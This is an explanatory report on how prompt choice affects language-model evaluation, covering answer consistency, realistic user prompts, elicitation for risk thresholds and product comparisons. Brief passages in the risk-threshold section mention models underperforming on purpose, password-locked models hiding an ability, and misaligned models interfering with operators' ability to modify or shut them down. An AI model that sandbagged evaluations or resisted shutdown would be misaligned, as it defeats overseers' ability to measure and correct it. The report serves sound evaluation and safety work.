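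| Standard for passing a question | GPT-4o's score above a 25% guessing baseline |
|---|---|
| Right in at least 51 of 100 runs | 21.7 points |
| Right in at least 90 of 100 runs | 11.1 points |
| Right in all 100 runs | 5.1 points |

GPT-4o's drop from 21.7 to 5.1 points means that on many questions it was usually right but not always. Meincke and colleagues point out that under the strictest standard it isn't significantly better than guessing, but this comparison is too harsh, because the 25% baseline assumes a guesser who picks one answer per question and sticks to it. Someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never pass under any of the three standards.

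A prompt can affect how consistently a model answers correctly without changing the share of questions it usually gets right. When the researchers removed an instruction about the answer's format, to make the prompt more like an ordinary request, the share of questions GPT-4o got right every time fell by 8.6 points. The share it got right in most runs fell by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. Some of the larger drop may be due to a scoring problem.

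They also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". The two prompts did about equally well overall, but accuracy on one question was 61 points higher with "please" and on another 63 points higher with the order. These are the most extreme of 198 questions, but with 100 runs per prompt, luck can't explain gaps this large.

GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones are inconsistent too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents that browse the web or handle customer service requests. They ran each task five times and also tried five rewordings of it. If p is the share of runs in which a model completes a task, they define:

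consistency on the task = (2p − 1)²

Consistency is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails on a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two models each complete 60% of tasks on average. A model that completes the same 60% every time has a consistency of 1, while one with a 60% chance on every task has a consistency of 0.04. Estimates from five runs are somewhat too high, since a task with a 50% chance of success would average 0.2 instead of 0.

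Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency was still low in the newest models, and that larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. The newest models were modestly more robust to rewording.

This matters more when no one checks the work. In their comment to NIST, the Princeton University researchers argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work unsupervised. Such an agent has only a 12% chance of getting 20 independent tasks all right.

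A user who asks the same question several times can treat changing answers as a warning sign, even without knowing the correct answer. Taking the majority answer can also help. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly each time, the majority of five independent answers is right 84% of the time. But if the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, and the user can't tell which case applies to their question.

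### Collecting realistic prompts

To estimate what users get, an evaluator needs prompts like the ones users write. Chat logs contain real requests, including vague and incomplete ones. But as Chang and colleagues note, logs don't come with correct answers, and it is often unclear what the person wanted. A language model can grade the replies, but this introduces errors. Logs are most useful for learning how people phrase requests, how much they leave out and how often they try again.

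Paraphrases are easy to produce and can be scored with the original answer key, which is why most of the studies in "Choosing the quantity the score should estimate" used them. Someone still has to check them. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told a language model to rewrite their medical cases without adding or removing any facts, but a doctor found that 8 of the 60 rewrites had changed the content or made the case sound more or less urgent. Real users also leave facts out, an important source of failure that even accurate paraphrases don't test.

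Evaluators can also recruit users, give each one a question with a known answer, and let them ask the model in their own way, as in *ChatBench*. The messages are realistic, and the model's answers can be checked against a key. This method costs more, and people may behave differently when the question isn't their own.

Recruiting more people is usually better than asking each person more questions. Suppose average accuracy is 60%, and accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 500 different questions in total, the standard error is about 3.0 points for 50 people who answer 10 each, but 5.2 points for 10 people who answer 50 each. Evaluators can also reuse people's first messages to test other models, but not their later messages, which respond to what the original model wrote.

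Simulated users are so far a poor substitute for real ones, though they would be cheaper. Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did, and its results on individual scenarios barely predicted theirs.

Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on some of the real conversations they had collected, then used it to predict people's accuracy on new questions. Training raised the correlation with real results from 0.41 to 0.63 for people using GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for people using Llama, although testing Llama alone with free-form answers already gave 0.61. A simulator may therefore help extend a study of real users to more questions, but evaluators should check it against people like those who will use the product.

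### Products that rewrite the request

People increasingly use products that do the prompting for them. Such a product can expand a short request, plan the work, run a search and ask for missing details before the model answers. If it does this well, a casual user benefits from the company's tuning, and the score from an optimized prompt better predicts what that user gets.

A 2026 study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models without a product around them, and the models did nearly as well with informal messages as with the exam-style prompt. In the four emergency cases, 60% of the written answers made the urgency of the advice depend on something the patient was asked to check or report. In a real conversation, the patient could reply and might supply some of the facts they had left out, a benefit that a single-message test can't measure.

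By contrast, *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, argues that newer systems haven't reduced the need for careful prompts. It cites experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which needed people to break tasks into explicit steps. This is an opinion from September 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then, but more recent consistency results from Rabanser and colleagues suggest that some of the problem remains.

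Rewriting also can't solve every problem. A product can prompt the user for a missing symptom, but only the user can supply it. The product might help the user judge by giving one well-supported answer instead of several possibilities, but the user still has to decide whether to trust that answer.

Evaluators can measure how much of the gap a product closes by testing the whole product, including its rewriting step. They would run it on people's original messages, let people answer any follow-up questions, and then repeat the test with messages written by an expert. If the product gets 70% with the original messages and 73% with the expert's, better prompting by users could add about 3 points. Scoring people's final decisions as well would show how many of the product's correct answers they use.

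## When the score is used for a risk threshold

Some people want a model's help to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, and they may try much harder than the users in the last section. AI companies therefore set risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. To show that a model is below a threshold, a company needs an upper bound on the model's ability, so it has to argue that the model can't reach the threshold even for the people who try hardest.

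An optimized score gives only a lower bound on a model's best-case performance. A pass that holds up on new questions shows that the model has the ability the test measures, but a failure shows only that this search didn't find a prompt that works.

The tests are usually stand-ins for the harm itself, so a pass is limited evidence that a model could cause it. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has. For example, a model must be able to write a working program to carry out a cyberattack by itself, but it may have that skill and still lack others it needs. A failure is therefore more informative about harm than a pass, but a better prompt could overturn it.

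### The ceiling for a particular adversary

An evaluator can describe an adversary by their skill, money, time and access to the model, and limit the set S to the prompts and pipelines that this adversary could find or build. The ceiling over S is then the highest score the adversary could get from the model. The ceiling over all possible prompts is no use here because it is always 100%, so every model would cross every threshold.

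The kind of access people have to a model can matter more than the quality of their prompts. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test of some dangerous skill with a plain prompt and 44% with the best prompt a skilled person could find in a month. Someone with a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the model, could train it further and reach 58%, which no prompt search would have revealed. If the threshold is 50%, its developer could offer the model through its own website but couldn't safely publish the weights.

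Which prompts belong in S also depends on what the adversary knows. An expert could put their expertise into a prompt, much as Hu and Tang's handwritten instruction explained the TREC categories. A company worried about novices should leave out of S any prompt that contains knowledge a novice couldn't get without the model. But novices can copy prompts, so once an expert publishes a good one, it belongs in S for everyone who can find it.

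There is also more than one adversary. Suppose 50 groups each run an optimizer, and each run has a 98% chance of returning a prompt with a true accuracy of 40% and a 2% chance of returning one with 60%. The procedure score is 40.4%, but there is a 64% chance that at least one group gets a 60% prompt. The procedure score is therefore too low to use for a risk threshold, because the most successful group can cause the harm.

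### METR's guidelines

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines for estimating what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work. Testing a model as it is would miss abilities that someone could unlock by stealing and modifying it. If a company releases the model widely, some users will also try many approaches, and METR considered it hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompts and tools could achieve. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the test's specific tasks while keeping most of its underlying ability.

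The process uses development tasks and test tasks, which correspond roughly to the selection and held-out questions in a prompt search. The evaluator first makes sure the model can follow instructions and use tools, and gives it room to reason. They then run it on the development tasks, look for the most important causes of failure, fix what they can, and repeat. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the top five if fixing those only brings up new ones. Finally, they run the model on the test tasks, read the failed runs and sort the failures into three kinds.

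| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Repairs the problem and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept | Leaves it as a failure, after an honest attempt to fix such problems on the development tasks |
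| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Either repairs it like a spurious failure, or works on it beforehand and leaves whatever remains |

Repairing failures on the test tasks would be cheating in most evaluations, but it makes sense here because an adversary could make the same repairs. The evaluator's method can affect the decision, however. Suppose a model succeeds on 44 of 100 test tasks, refuses 5 and loses 4 to software crashes. Counting those nine runs as successes gives 53%, which is probably too high because the model would have failed some of them anyway. Repairing and rerunning them would give about 48% if the model succeeded on them as often as on the other 91 tasks. The guidelines permit both methods, so the choice between them could determine whether the model reaches a 50% threshold.

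Sorting failures into spurious and real ones also takes judgment. METR suggests that a failure caused by a model's bad habit is spurious if the habit keeps recurring in the same direction and an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it. By the same guidance, a failure caused by a missing fact is spurious if the fact is useful in general and one piece of text in the prompt could supply it for every task, like the current date or an explanation of the tools. If the model lacked a hint that helps only with a particular task, the failure is real. Optimized prompts blur this distinction, as GEPA's mathematics prompt shows. It was a single text used for every problem, but much of it was tips for narrow types of problem.

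In a risk evaluation that uses separate test tasks, overfitting can make the score too low, because a pipeline that fits the development tasks too closely may do worse on other tasks than a simpler one. In most other evaluations, the concern is that overfitting makes the score too high. The warning sign is a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks, especially if the model fails in different ways on the two sets. METR suggests also testing a less closely fitted version to see whether it does better.

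An evaluator can check the whole process by running it on a model with a known hidden ability, such as one trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If the process can't bring out that model's full ability without the password, failing to find an ability in another model is weak evidence that the other model lacks it. METR suggested this check but didn't require it.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. The margin allows for what the model might do with more elicitation, scale or time. The evaluators don't have to rule out that another team could find a large gain within a week by trying 100 strategies. This exemption was reasonable in 2024. It is harder to justify for prompts now that evaluators can run an optimizer that tries dozens of them for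 a few dollars. It still makes sense for strategies that involve new tools or further training, which take people much more time.

METR called its recommendations "reasoned guesses". It hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as it expected. METR acknowledges on its *Resources* page that the method can underestimate a model if its weaknesses are easy to fix but don't show up as specific failures, and overestimate a model if the evaluator wrongly treats real failures as spurious. METR aimed for a process that a small, experienced team could complete within a month.

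### How large the safety margin should be

To estimate roughly how much further work can raise a score, METR compared versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering hard science questions. The raw model completed 5% of the tasks with a simple program that let it run commands. OpenAI's training in following instructions and using tools raised this to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step, and this raised the share to 38%.

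The last gain, from 30% to 38%, wasn't statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that it isn't easy to make a well-trained model dramatically more capable. But a safety margin has to cover what an adversary might achieve, so the upper end of the gain's confidence interval matters more than whether the interval includes zero. Each score has a 95% interval of plus or minus 6 points. If the errors were independent, the interval for the gain would reach about 16 points. Both agents did the same tasks, so a paired comparison would probably give a somewhat lower upper end.

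The measured gain could also be too high or too low for other reasons. METR chose tasks of about the right difficulty to show differences between these agents, which probably exaggerated the gain. But it couldn't train the model freely and left out several obvious techniques. OpenAI may also have optimized the model more for everyday tasks like these than for dangerous ones, where easy improvements could remain. An evaluator who did less work could also get a much lower score. Two open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so an evaluator can easily understate a model's ability by accident.

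GPT-4 is far behind current models, and the gains in more recent work vary too much for 8 points to be a general margin. GEPA's prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini beat the starting prompt on HotpotQA by 31 points, while the rewritten pipelines that Wang and colleagues tested on new terminal tasks did no better than the original. A margin should therefore be based on results from the same kind of task and a similar model.

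A company could also use its own history. Suppose it records how much each past model's score rose in the year after its risk evaluation, as people found better prompts and tools. If the next model is comparable to the earlier ones, the chance that its gain will exceed the largest of n past gains is:

chance of exceeding the largest past gain = 1/(n + 1)

With six past models, this chance is one in seven, and reducing it to 5% takes 19 models. Companies change their models and training methods so quickly that 19 comparable ones would be hard to find. Results from past models can therefore show that a margin is too small, but there will rarely be enough of them to show that a margin is large enough.

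### Whose effort evaluators have to match

Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires evaluators to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being assessed. Evaluators must also test the model the way people are expected to use it, including its tools and the software around it. The chapter is part of a voluntary code that companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it covers providers of the most advanced models.

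Companies that sign the code also have to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for evaluators having elicited too little of the model's capability, and companies can base it on how accurate similar assessments were in the past. The chapter doesn't say how large the margin should be. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is about the month that METR had in mind for a small team. An adversary can keep searching for as long as the model is available, so a team that matches the adversary's skill for a month may still put in less total effort, and the margin has to cover the difference.

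Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI similarly tries to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model (a description of who might cause harm and how) could extract from the model. Its evaluators use the most capable settings, the best available software around the model, and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI still treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. A model may also underperform on purpose, which a prompt search can't rule out. In that case, OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes this or to use a conservative upper bound instead of the measured score.

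The effort also depends on access. OpenAI gives the example of training a model further if the company plans to release its weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Before the company released the weights of gpt-oss, they trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The trained model still did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" risk threshold in both areas.

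This only estimates the upper bound, and someone could still find a better training method. But few adversaries have OpenAI's staff and computing power, so an evaluator who tries this hard has probably gone further than most people who will download the model. For a model with public weights, that is much better evidence of the upper bound than a prompt search.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to produce known types of chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns new types of weapon and assumes a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programs. Anthropic says it focuses on realistic teams. The same model has a different ceiling for each of these groups, so an evaluator who has tested only prompts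 the first group might write has learned little about the second threshold.

Some risks involve no outside adversary whose budget and skill could set a limit on the search for a good prompt. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its safety framework to include scenarios in which a misaligned model might interfere with its operators' ability to direct, modify or shut it down. The second part of the EU rule is more useful for these risks, because it requires the evaluator to test the model with the tools and software it will have in actual use.

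A company can take precautions even when it can't establish an upper bound, as OpenAI did with Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", its highest threshold, in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. Less than four weeks later, the company concluded from further testing that Astra did meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

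If OpenAI had waited for proof that Astra had reached the threshold, the model would have spent those weeks under weaker controls. The case shows that a company can base a decision on being unable to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, though one case isn't enough to tell how often this kind of caution turns out to be unnecessary.

### A score of 44% and a threshold of 50%

Suppose a company has set a threshold of 50% on a test of a dangerous skill. An evaluator runs an optimizer, takes the winning prompt and tries it on 100 held-out questions. The model gets 44 right. The score is below the threshold, but it has a sampling error, and the one-sided 95% upper limit is:

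0.44 + 1.645 × √(0.44 × 0.56/100) = 0.522

A limit calculated this way is at or above the prompt's true accuracy in about 95% of evaluations. The limit here is 52.2%, which is above the 50% threshold, so the test hasn't excluded the threshold even for this one prompt. It would have done so if the model had gotten 41 or fewer right.

The limit accounts only for chance variation from testing on 100 questions, so the safety margin is there to cover the possibility that an adversary finds a better prompt. The table uses METR's 8 points only as an illustration and assumes that the score stays at 44%.

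| Held-out questions | Upper limit for this prompt | Upper limit plus 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.2 | 60.2 |
| 200 | 49.8 | 57.8 |
| 1,000 | 46.6 | 54.6 |
| Unlimited | 44.0 | 52.0 |

With 200 questions, a score of 44% would be just low enough to rule out the 50% threshold for this prompt. With the 8-point margin added, no number of questions would be enough, because 44 plus 8 is more than 50. On a test of 100 questions, the model would have to score 34% or less to rule out the threshold with the margin included. An evaluator who gets 44% should therefore spend the remaining time on elicitation instead of writing more questions. If a second team with different methods and a much larger budget can't get above 45%, that would support a smaller margin, although it wouldn't prove that no better prompt exists.

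The selection score usually runs high, but its inflation is a poor substitute for a safety margin because it is unrelated to how much better an adversary's prompt could be. Inflation also falls as the selection set grows, so a better test would leave a smaller margin.

If the evaluator still can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, the company can act as if it has, as OpenAI did with Astra. It can also limit adversaries' access, for example by keeping the weights private or offering the riskiest abilities only to vetted users. These limits don't change the model, but they remove some prompts and pipelines from S, which may lower the best performance an adversary can get from the model.

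### The case against taking the maximum

A policy of always assuming the highest plausible ability will sometimes restrict harmless models. Suppose an evaluator has found the best prompt that any adversary could find, and the model's true accuracy with it is 40%. With a threshold of 50%, 100 questions and no margin, the evaluator would still fail 38% of the time to rule out that the model meets the threshold. Adding a margin makes these false alarms more common.

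False alarms can be expensive. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its stricter security standards had brought great cost and delays to its research. The standards were a response to both Astra and a separate security incident.

Some false alarms are avoidable. With 400 questions instead of 100, the 38% in the example falls to about 1%. Whether the rest are worth accepting depends on the costs. If needlessly restricting a model costs F and wrongly clearing a dangerous one costs M, then restricting it is the better choice when the probability p that it is over the threshold satisfies:

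p > F/(F + M)

If a miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should restrict the model whenever p is above about 5%. The evaluator can't read p directly from a test score, because p also depends on how likely a better prompt is. But by this formula, a company can reasonably restrict a model that is probably harmless. Starting with measures that are easy to reverse also helps, since these lower F.

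Another objection is that the maximum may come from a search no real adversary could run. The evaluator has an answer key, a version of the model without refusals and perhaps a large computing budget. Someone who judges prompts by eye gains little from trying more of them, as the simulation in "Estimating what users get" showed. This is a good reason to describe the adversary before the search starts, but a weaker reason to discount a high score afterwards, because evaluators can easily underestimate what other people will manage. Adversaries can also check some results without an answer key, such as whether a program runs. A company can account for refusals separately, as OpenAI does by first assessing what the model can do and then whether the safeguards would stop people from using those capabilities.

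A high score can also be luck. When an evaluator tries many prompts, the best measured score can reach the threshold even if no prompt's true score does, which is an example of the winner's curse. The evaluator should therefore test the winning prompt on new questions before concluding that the model has crossed the threshold. If the new score is much lower, the evaluator should use that score instead, along with its upper limit and the safety margin.

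A single success on a very difficult task is harder to interpret. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. METR lists successes on very hard tasks as a warning sign, because they may mean that a lucky guess is enough. But a company has an interest in explaining such results away, so evaluators shouldn't dismiss them too readily. METR recommends changing and rerunning a task after a suspicious success only if there is a clear bug, or if people who try the task again find it much easier than originally estimated.

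If an adversary can tell which attempt worked and failures do them little harm, a 1% success rate may be all they need, and the evaluator should count the task as solved if any of a realistic number of attempts succeeds. If the adversary can't recognize the right answer, or a failed attempt would expose them, the success rate of a single attempt is a better measure of the risk. The evaluator should decide before the test which rule to use and how many attempts the adversary could realistically make.

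## When the score is used to compare products

A company buying a model needs to know which one will work best in its own product, at a price it is willing to pay, rather than the upper bound on what each model could do for anyone. An error that raises every model's score equally does little harm, because the ranking stays the same. The choice of prompt is a bigger problem, because it can favor one model over another even when every score is accurate.

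### Three ways to run the comparison

A same-prompt comparison gives every model one template, as most public leaderboards do. It suits a buyer who will write one plain prompt and leave it unchanged, or who wants to switch models later without rewriting prompts. HELM uses simple prompts for a similar reason, to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations". The comparison is unfair if the template suits one model better than the others. This can easily happen when a company tests a new model with the prompt it has spent a year refining for its current one.

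A tuned-prompt comparison runs an optimizer separately for each model at the same search budget, then tests the resulting prompts on held-out questions. It estimates each model's procedure score, so it suits a company that will tune one template and use it for all its traffic. It can be unfair if the optimizer works better with some models than others, or if the budgets are nominally equal but differ in practice.

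An average-prompt comparison ranks models by their average score across a set of prompts. It suits a company whose staff or customers will write their own prompts. It is unfair if the prompts come from a source that favors one model, such as one of the competing models. It can also penalize a model for failing on prompts that nobody would use.

No single protocol can serve all three buyers, as models A and B showed in the ten-template example.

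### The Gemini launch

Google's launch of Gemini Ultra in December 2023 shows how much can depend on the way a test is run. Google announced that the model had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first to beat the human experts' score of 89.8%. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives results for several ways of running the test.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, without written reasoning | 84.0 | 84.2 |
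| Five worked examples in the prompt | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 32 reasoned answers, with a fallback | 90.0 | 87.3 |

In the last method, the model answers each question 32 times, reasoning before each answer. If enough of the answers agree, the program accepts the majority answer. Otherwise it uses the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability without reasoning. Google used separate validation questions to set the required level of agreement for each model.

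This was a reasonable tuned comparison in some respects, since GPT-4 got the same number of attempts and its own threshold. But Google chose the method and reported that Gemini Ultra did best with it. The method raised Gemini's score by 6 points and GPT-4's by 3. A different method with the same number of calls might have suited GPT-4 better.

Google compared the models less carefully on its product page than in its technical report. It put Gemini's 90.0% next to the 86.4% that GPT-4 scored with five worked examples, and noted in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed. With five examples for both models, GPT-4 led by 2.7 points. The Decoder, a technology news site, called Google's message somewhat misleading.

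The following week, Microsoft, which had invested heavily in GPT-4's developer, responded with its own pipeline. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reports that GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls per question, 89.56% with 20, and 90.10% with a longer pipeline that also used simpler prompts. The project took a couple of days.

Microsoft's lead over Gemini was 0.06 points, or about eight of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. The standard error of each score is about 0.25 points, so this is a tie. Microsoft also knew the score it had to beat. A team that keeps extending its pipeline until it passes a rival will nearly always end up slightly ahead, so the size of its lead is weak evidence about the models. A buyer who planned to ask each question once would have learned more from the first two rows of the table, where GPT-4 was level or ahead.

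### The Stanford study

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues tested the effect of prompts on model rankings more systematically in *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2025). The first version, posted in November 2025, covered four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3 Mini. The later version covers six, including a Llama model. Both use seven benchmarks, three on general reasoning and knowledge and four on medicine.

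The study compared five prompting methods. The baseline was HELM's standard prompt, which doesn't include an instruction to reason. The second method put the same prompt instruction into DSPy's format, and the third added an instruction to reason step by step. The other two methods were optimizers. One tried random sets of up to three worked examples that the model had answered correctly, and the other was MIPROv2. Neither optimizer used the test questions.

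In the later version, the prompts that asked for reasoning raised accuracy by 6% on average over HELM's standard prompts, and the rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. The request for reasoning alone raised average accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the optimizers added only another 0.1 points. For MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, one of MIPROv2's instructions described a busy emergency room and warned the model that a patient's life might depend on its accuracy. Claude scored 34.7% on that test with MIPROv2 and 35.3% with a plain request for reasoning.

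Aali and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for why reasoning makes models less sensitive to the prompt. If a prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning that the model writes, then:

change in answer probabilities ≤ change in reasoning probabilities

The model's preferred answer can't change if the left side is less than half of that answer's lead over the runner-up. This doesn't show that two prompts lead to similar reasoning, which someone would have to measure. A prompt can also affect the final answer directly, for instance by changing its format.

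The finding that optimizers add almost nothing may not extend to other optimizers. In the six-test comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, GEPA beat MIPROv2 by 6.5 points on average with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average also doesn't show failures, such as when an optimizer lowered the Llama model's score from 64.7% to 56.5%. A company that also tested the starting prompt would notice such a drop and keep that prompt.

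### Which of the ranking changes are real

For each model and benchmark, Aali and colleagues took the best result from the five methods, then ranked the models by these results. They picked the best method by its test score, so the winner's curse applies. If all five methods were equally good, the best score on a benchmark of 1,000 questions would be about 1 to 1.5 points too high. On MedBullets, a set of 308 medical exam questions, it would be 2 to 3 points too high. Much of this bias cancels when every model gets the same treatment, but some may remain.

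The table gives all the scores for two of the reversals they report, both between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 Mini.

| Method | MMLU-Pro: Claude | MMLU-Pro: o3 Mini | MedCalc-Bench: Claude | MedCalc-Bench: o3 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt | 76.3 | 77.1 | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| Same instruction, DSPy's format | 77.7 | 78.4 | 20.6 | 33.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 79.7 | 76.2 | 35.3 | 34.2 |
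| Random search over examples | 80.1 | 76.5 | 34.1 | 34.7 |
| MIPROv2 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 34.7 | 34.3 |

On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini's lead of 77.1% to 76.3% becomes a lead for Claude of 80.6% to 78.4% when each model is scored with its best method. The 95% intervals are about 3 points either way, so both leads are within the margin of error. Choosing the best method for each model helped o3 Mini, whose best score came from a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning, so that choice didn't cause the reversal. When both models use the same method, Claude leads by 3.5 to 4.5 points on each of the last three methods. Claude may well be better here, but those three results come from the same questions, so they aren't independent confirmations.

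The result on MedCalc-Bench is much clearer. Claude's gain of 14 points is about seven standard errors, so the 13-point gap under the standard prompt really did close, though we can't tell which model is better after tuning because the lead changes from one method to the next. The gap closed because o3 Mini reasons before it answers whatever the prompt says, while Claude, which ran without its built-in reasoning, did so only when the prompt told it to, and the standard prompt didn't.

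GPT-4o's move past Gemini 2.0 Flash on GSM8K also holds up, since its final lead of 6.5 points is more than four standard errors. The number of benchmarks on which rankings changed is weaker evidence than these individual gaps. Two equally good models would swap places half the time if tested twice on fresh questions. Six models make 15 pairs, and a swap in any pair changes the ranking.

The first version described the best of the five scores as an estimate of each model's "ceiling". The later version rightly dropped that description, since a sixth method might have produced a higher score. Buyers lose little without an estimate of the ceiling, because they need to know how well a model will perform with the tuning they can do.

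### Tuning before buying

*Optimization before Evaluation*, by researchers at the software company SAP and at Stanford, argues that buyers should tune a prompt for each model before comparing the models. A company building an application can change the prompt as well as the model, so it is choosing a combination of the two. If it tests every model with one fixed prompt, it finds the model that works best with that prompt, which it may never use.

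*Optimization before Evaluation* tested five models from 2024, labeled A to E and unrelated to the invented models A and B. It used three public tests and five of SAP's own, which included answering questions about product documentation and extracting data from delivery notes. An optimizer called TextGrad used GPT-4o to criticize and rewrite the instructions, and kept a new version only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation questions.

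The study measured the change in rankings with Kendall's tau, which, when there are no ties, is:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It averaged 0.23 over the eight tests, so only about six in ten pairs kept their order. With a second optimizer, which also chose worked examples, the average was 0.36 on the three public tests.

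These low figures overstate the effect of tuning, because some of the original rankings were mostly noise. On GSM8K, the five models scored between 80.7% and 85.0% on 300 questions before tuning, with standard errors of about 2 points. Using the same prompts on different questions could also have changed their order.

A more useful measure is how much a buyer loses by not comparing the models with tuned prompts. Suppose a company picks the model that leads with the default prompt, tunes a prompt for that model only, and keeps the better of the default and tuned prompts. The table compares the company's result with the best result from any of the five models, using the scores for tuned instructions in *Optimization before Evaluation*.

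| Test | Leader with the default prompt | Its better score | Best score from any model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | B | 89.7 | 93.0 (D) | 3.3 |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | C | 97.4 | 97.4 (C) | 0 |
| Database queries | C | 67.4 | 72.6 (E) | 5.2 |
| Routing requests | B and C tied | 89.2 or 88.6 | 89.2 (B) | 0 or 0.6 |
| Product documentation | A and D tied | 82.4 or 81.6 | 82.4 (A) | 0 or 0.8 |
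| Consulting questions | C | 68.2 | 71.3 (E) | 3.0 |
| Delivery notes | D | 79.4 | 79.4 (D) | 0 |

The average loss is about 1.8 points. The true figure is probably lower, because the table identifies the best model by its test score and each optimizer ran only once. The largest loss, on the database test, is also the least reliable, because that test had only 56 examples and all of them were in the test set, including those used for tuning.

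The table leaves out MMLU because the published figures for it contain an error. In three of the four columns, all five models have exactly the same scores on MMLU as on GSM8K. One of these scores, 86.33%, is impossible on a test of 833 questions. The paper's text also names B as the best model on MMLU after tuning, but its results table shows D.

Some of the gains came from fixing the answer format. Model D, a small open model, got a problem about trees right but ended its reply by saying that 91 trees were left "after 10 years". The scoring program took the last number, 10, as the answer. The tuned prompt included an instruction to put the answer at the end, and D rose from 81.3% to 93.0% on GSM8K, ahead of all the larger models. On the delivery notes, B rose from 24.6% to 73.1%, at least partly because it stopped returning empty results.

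Whether such gains should count depends on the product. The improvement is real if a company's software will extract the answer by the same rule, but if customers will read the replies themselves, D was already giving them the right number of trees. Reading a few dozen failed answers before tuning would reveal most problems of this kind with little effort.

Tuning also made some models worse. When the optimizer chose worked examples for GSM8K, model C fell from 92.7% to 82.3%. In an appendix, *Optimization before Evaluation* traces a similar failure by model E to a prompt that didn't make clear that the examples were only examples. E answered all of them, and the scoring program took its first answer. The paper suggests that the prompt's style was unfamiliar to E. GPT-4o wrote the prompts for every model in the study, so the tuning may have favored the models that respond best to GPT-4o's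 writing.

### What counts as an equal budget

A tuned-prompt comparison can also be unfair when the evaluator counts the budget in calls, because the same number of calls can produce different amounts of text. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compared GEPA with a new method on HotpotQA at the same number of calls. GEPA generated about 70 million characters of candidate text, and the new method generated about 46 million. Models also differ in this way, since some write much longer answers than others.

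Spending the same amount on tuning each model gives yet another result. If one model costs a tenth as much per answer as another, the same money pays for ten times as many scored answers. A company should probably compare models at equal spending, because money is what it has to spend. A researcher who wants to know how well two models respond to tuning would do better to give each the same number of scored answers.

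The starting prompt also matters because it may already contain optimization work. The new method in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* started from a prompt that GEPA had produced in a search of 600 calls, so its full budget includes those calls. In a company, the prompt for the current model may contain months of staff work. The simplest remedy is to start every model from the same short instruction, then add the existing prompt to every model's shortlist.

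Even with equal budgets, a single optimizer may not help every model equally. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compared six optimizers on five models. The paper's own optimizer came first with every model, by 1.0 to 2.7 points. Three other optimizers, including MIPROv2, came second with at least one model, but each finished fourth or worse with another. An evaluator can reduce this problem by splitting each model's budget among two or three optimizers and keeping the prompt that scores best on the selection set.

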